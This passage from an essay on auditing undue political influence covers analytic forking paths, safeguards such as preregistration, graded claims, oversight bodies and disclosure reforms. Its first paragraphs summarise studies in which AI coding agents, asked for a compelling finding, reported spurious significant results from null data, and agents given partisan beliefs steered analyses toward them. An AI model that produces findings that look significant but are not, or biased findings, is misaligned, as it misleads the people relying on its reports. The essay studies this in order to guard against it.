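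An auditor can also be misled by having many possible analyses to choose from. With three definitions of a tie, four periods, three comparison groups and two ways to count a favourable decision, an auditor can run 72 analyses of the same records. On average, three or four will be statistically significant at the 5% level even if there is no real association between ties and decisions. The auditor can report those and drop the rest in good faith, because every analysis has some defect, and defects are easier to notice when the result is disappointing.

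AI agents make this kind of search very easy. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, depending on the agent. Even if undue influence always produced a significant result, a result from such a search would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.85 for the agent that reported significant results least often and 1.02 for the one that reported them most often. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem, because the data had also influenced which tests they counted.

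Political beliefs can influence which analyses someone tries, without any dishonesty. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave some AI agents a short statement of pro-immigration beliefs and others the opposite, then told them all to analyse survey data rigorously to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first but diverged over ten rounds as the agents chose what to try next. When an early estimate was negative, an agent with anti-immigration beliefs accepted it, while one with pro-immigration beliefs blamed a confounder and adjusted for it. The final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who analysed the same data.

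Three experts checked 40 of these analyses, from both sides, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The experts saw only a summary of the final analysis, so they could not tell that the agent had fitted 100 models and picked one. Auditors run the same risk whether they are examining their own party or the one they vote against.

The following remedies make this harder.

1. Register the plan. The auditor posts a dated copy of the definitions, dates, comparison group and tests before joining ties to outcomes. The plan has to cover the whole analysis. When Miao and colleagues fixed only the quantity that the agents had to estimate, agents with opposing beliefs still disagreed. An auditor who later departs from the plan should label the new result as exploratory and test it on fresh data.
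2. Publish everything, including the nulls. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the probability that a reasonable analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. An auditor with 72 possible analyses can run them all and show where the preferred one falls.
3. Apply the same method to both parties. If officials reward their supporters, Republican donors should do better under a Republican president and Democratic donors under a Democratic one. If Republican donors do equally well under both, they probably differ from other firms in some way that the auditor has not measured.
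4. Test placebo dates, as in a permutation test, and placebo decisions. A gift to one official should not predict the decisions of an office that the official doesn't influence.
5. Ask someone who doubts the result to review it. The auditor should choose this person before knowing the answer, and hand over the data, the code and a log of abandoned analyses.

### A scale of claims

The auditor's words should match the evidence, and each stronger claim does more harm if it is wrong.

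| Claim | What it requires | What happens if the suspicion is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| "Worth a document request" | A documented tie, a decision that helped the firm, and dates that make a link possible | Officials lose some time |
| "Connected firms did better than similar firms" | A planned comparison, published with its failures | Readers suspect honest firms despite the caveats |
| "Not explained by the stated criteria" | The same comparison after applying the official criteria to each case, with the agency's reply | Officials become afraid to use proper discretion |
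| "Undue influence is the best explanation" | Several independent signals, including one that the innocent explanations predict poorly, and replies from everyone accused | Named people suffer lasting damage and may sue |
| "Influence shown" | A document, payment or testimony that connects the benefit to the decision, with independent confirmation | Careers end, and prosecutors may pursue innocent people |

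The auditor can choose among them by comparing the harm of a mistaken action with the harm of a missed case. If a wrong accusation does nine times as much harm as a missed case, the auditor should accuse only when the probability of undue influence exceeds 90%. If a wasted document request does a ninth as much harm as a missed case, a probability of 10% is enough to justify one. At the 40% in the earlier example, the auditor should request records but not accuse anyone, because about 60 of every 100 people accused on evidence of that strength would be innocent.

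A false accusation can harm people other than the accused. A 1% fall in the share price of a $4 trillion company costs its shareholders $40 billion. Officials who see a colleague accused for meeting a company may stop taking useful advice. People who have read several false accusations are less likely to believe a true one.

A claim can be true of a group without being true of every member. Nobody can tell from the tariff study which exemptions political spending won, so a newspaper that used it to accuse one importer would be going well beyond the study's findings.

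Official auditors provide a model of careful wording. A 2026 report by the Commerce Department's inspector general noted that an office had awarded nearly all its announced funding within ten weeks, and that four companies had submitted support letters with similar language. The report lists both facts as "potential risks" to monitor and makes no finding of favouritism. Public Trust Tracker is similarly careful with the Megaspeed inquiry. It places the case at "Reported", the first of five stages, labels each allegation as an allegation, prints 31 responses from those involved, and does not name the Megaspeed executive.

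In May 2026, according to the Campaign Legal Center, Trump delayed an executive order that would have set up a voluntary 90-day government review of new AI models. He did so after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, raised the industry's concerns. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the review to 30 days. On the same day, a political committee funded almost entirely by Sacks and his wife gave $1 million to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC.

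These facts justify requesting the drafts of the order, the messages about it, and Sacks's account of the timing, but not claiming that the money bought the change. Sacks had already raised an estimated $12 million for Trump's 2024 campaign and advised him on AI, so Trump would probably have listened to him anyway. A draft from before the delay that already proposed a shorter review would weaken the suspicion, while a message tying the gift to the review period would be direct evidence for it. The centre also reports that Sacks received waivers to keep some AI investments while in office, which is a conflict of interest regardless of what the drafts contain.

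### Who can obtain direct evidence

Direct evidence is mostly in private files, so outside auditors have to persuade someone with legal access to look.

Inspectors general are often the best choice for a question about one agency. They can audit a programme or investigate a person, and they refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) lists requests from Congress and hotline tips among the factors it uses to choose audits, so a well-documented signal can reach the office by either route. The plan already included a review of chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. But the review's stated aim is to determine whether BIS set up adequate oversight measures, which would not explain why officials approved the exports.

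A clean audit may also prove little. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, a law firm's summary, describes a check of 76 of the 17,801 licence applications for China that BIS approved in the five years to September 2022. None of the 76 broke the rules. If the inspector general drew them at random, as many as 3.9% of the approvals, or about 690, could still have broken the rules. An approval that follows every rule can also be a favour, because the rules leave officials a choice.

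Inspectors general work slowly, and their offices are shrinking. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS had not done enough to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong. The office announced the audit in July 2024 and issued it in June 2026, with parts of the public version blacked out. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) reports that Trump fired 11 of the 13 inspectors general of cabinet departments. By May 2026, the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024, and investigative reports were down 25% from the 2020–2024 average. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026) argues that several of the removals were closely tied to critical reports or to whistleblower disclosures that the inspectors general had passed to Congress.

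The Government Accountability Office can compare agencies, which an inspector general usually can't, but it mostly works on what Congress asks for. Its access to the White House is weak. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney to learn who had met with his energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case for lack of standing. A 2017 law strengthened its right to sue agencies for records. The office also hears complaints from companies that lose federal contracts and normally decides them within 100 days. The losing company's lawyers can often see the agency's file under a secrecy order.

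Congressional committees can compel testimony if the majority agrees. Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, report that Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, pushed for the vote on the Lutnick subpoena, and that the committee's leaders from both parties were open to a subpoena for Nvidia's whole board. The board chose the size of the ballroom gift, so its minutes could show what directors expected from it. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said Nvidia's general counsel had testified to having direct access to shape export rules before Commerce issued them, and to sharing drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. An auditor should quote the transcript rather than Kim's summary.

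Members of the minority can mostly only request information. In October 2026, House Science Committee Democrats were still pressing the commerce and energy secretaries to answer earlier requests (*Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). But a request to preserve records, like the one about Nvidia that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published in November, can become useful when the minority gains control. Political Wire's *House Democrats Cast Wide Net* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the party is preparing investigations for when it takes control next year. Even a majority has trouble enforcing a subpoena against an official, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute a refusal.

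Anyone can file a Freedom of Information request. The law gives agencies 20 working days to respond, but complicated requests often take months or years. Agencies may also withhold trade secrets and internal deliberations. In a 2001 case about water rights, the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption for internal deliberations did not cover letters from outsiders arguing for their own interests. A company's arguments to an agency are therefore often easier to obtain than the staff's discussion of them. The best requests name the people, the dates and the subject.

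Courts can force both sides to hand over documents, but judges reviewing an agency's decision normally look only at the file the agency compiled. They make exceptions when there are strong signs of bad faith. In 2019 the Supreme Court compared the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census with its internal records and found that the reason seemed contrived. The case shows how a court can reject an official explanation, though it did not involve a favour to a company. Export decisions are harder to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from most ordinary judicial review.

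Whistleblowers may know things that aren't in any file. CBS News reported that Commerce investigators took stalled smuggling cases to the FBI. Federal employees can lawfully report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress, but giving confidential licence files to a journalist may be a crime. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) argues that weaker oversight deters people from coming forward. An auditor should ask whether a whistleblower saw the events personally and whether documents support the account, because even a sincere insider may not know why a superior made a decision.

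### When influence moves elsewhere

Once people know what auditors count, they have a reason to use other channels of influence. The Campaign Legal Center's list includes gifts to the ballroom, donations to a group that keeps its donors secret, payments to the Trump Organization and an investment in an oil start-up with ties to Trump. None of these would appear in the tariff study's data on lobbying and committee contributions. The variety may have other causes, since the White House asked for Nvidia's gift, but auditors who count only the old channels could conclude that influence has fallen when it has moved elsewhere. Red flags have the same weakness, since a favoured supplier can avoid the single-bidder flag by asking a friendly company to submit a losing bid.

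Keeping the method secret would make it harder to evade but would also let auditors change it to suit the result. As a compromise, auditors can deposit a dated plan with a university or archive, which publishes it after the decisions are made. They can also test decisions made before the method was published, and rely more on outcomes that are hard to disguise, such as the building defects in the South Korean study. If disclosed ties decline while the same firms keep winning, the auditor should look for a new channel of influence.

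### Which disclosures would help most

| New disclosure | What it would let auditors test | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Every licence and exemption request, including refusals | Whether connected firms win more often | Competitors would learn a firm's customers and plans |
| The official, date and request for each lobbying contact | Whether a lobbyist reached the person who decided | Firms and officials would speak less frankly |
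| Large gifts to officials' projects, and the donors behind election nonprofits | Whether influence has moved outside campaign accounts | People have a right to support causes privately |
| The time and exact value of officials' trades, within two days | Whether trades anticipate decisions | Officials' families would lose privacy |
| One identification number for each company in all federal records | Whether the auditor has missed ties | Some cost to agencies |

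A list of refusals would probably help most, because without it there is nothing to compare the approvals with. Protecting trade secrets is a serious objection to publishing one, since a licence application shows who wants to buy which chips and how many. For tariff exemptions, the government could publish the decisions after a year, with codes in place of names. Codes would not hide much about chip exports to China, where all the approved applications were for Nvidia or AMD products. For those exports, an inspector general could match the confidential files with donations and lobbying records, using a method that outsiders registered in advance, and publish only the results.

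Faster reporting of trades has the best supporting evidence, since a two-day deadline removed most of the suspicious price pattern around executives' stock options. Reports could omit account numbers and small holdings without weakening the timing test, and officials who want more privacy could hold only broad index funds.

Lobbying contacts are a harder case, because a firm that expects its rivals to read about a meeting may not share its best information. Ireland's register requires dates and recipients but not a transcript. An American version could name only senior officials and allow delayed disclosure of sensitive business matters.

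Donor disclosure faces the strongest legal objection. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights group, to reveal its members, who had faced violence and lost their jobs. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. A narrower rule might survive if it covered only gifts above, say, $100,000 from companies, or from their owners and executives, while the company has a licence, contract or enforcement case before the government. That would include most of the ties an auditor needs and leave out nearly everyone who gives to a cause because they believe in it.
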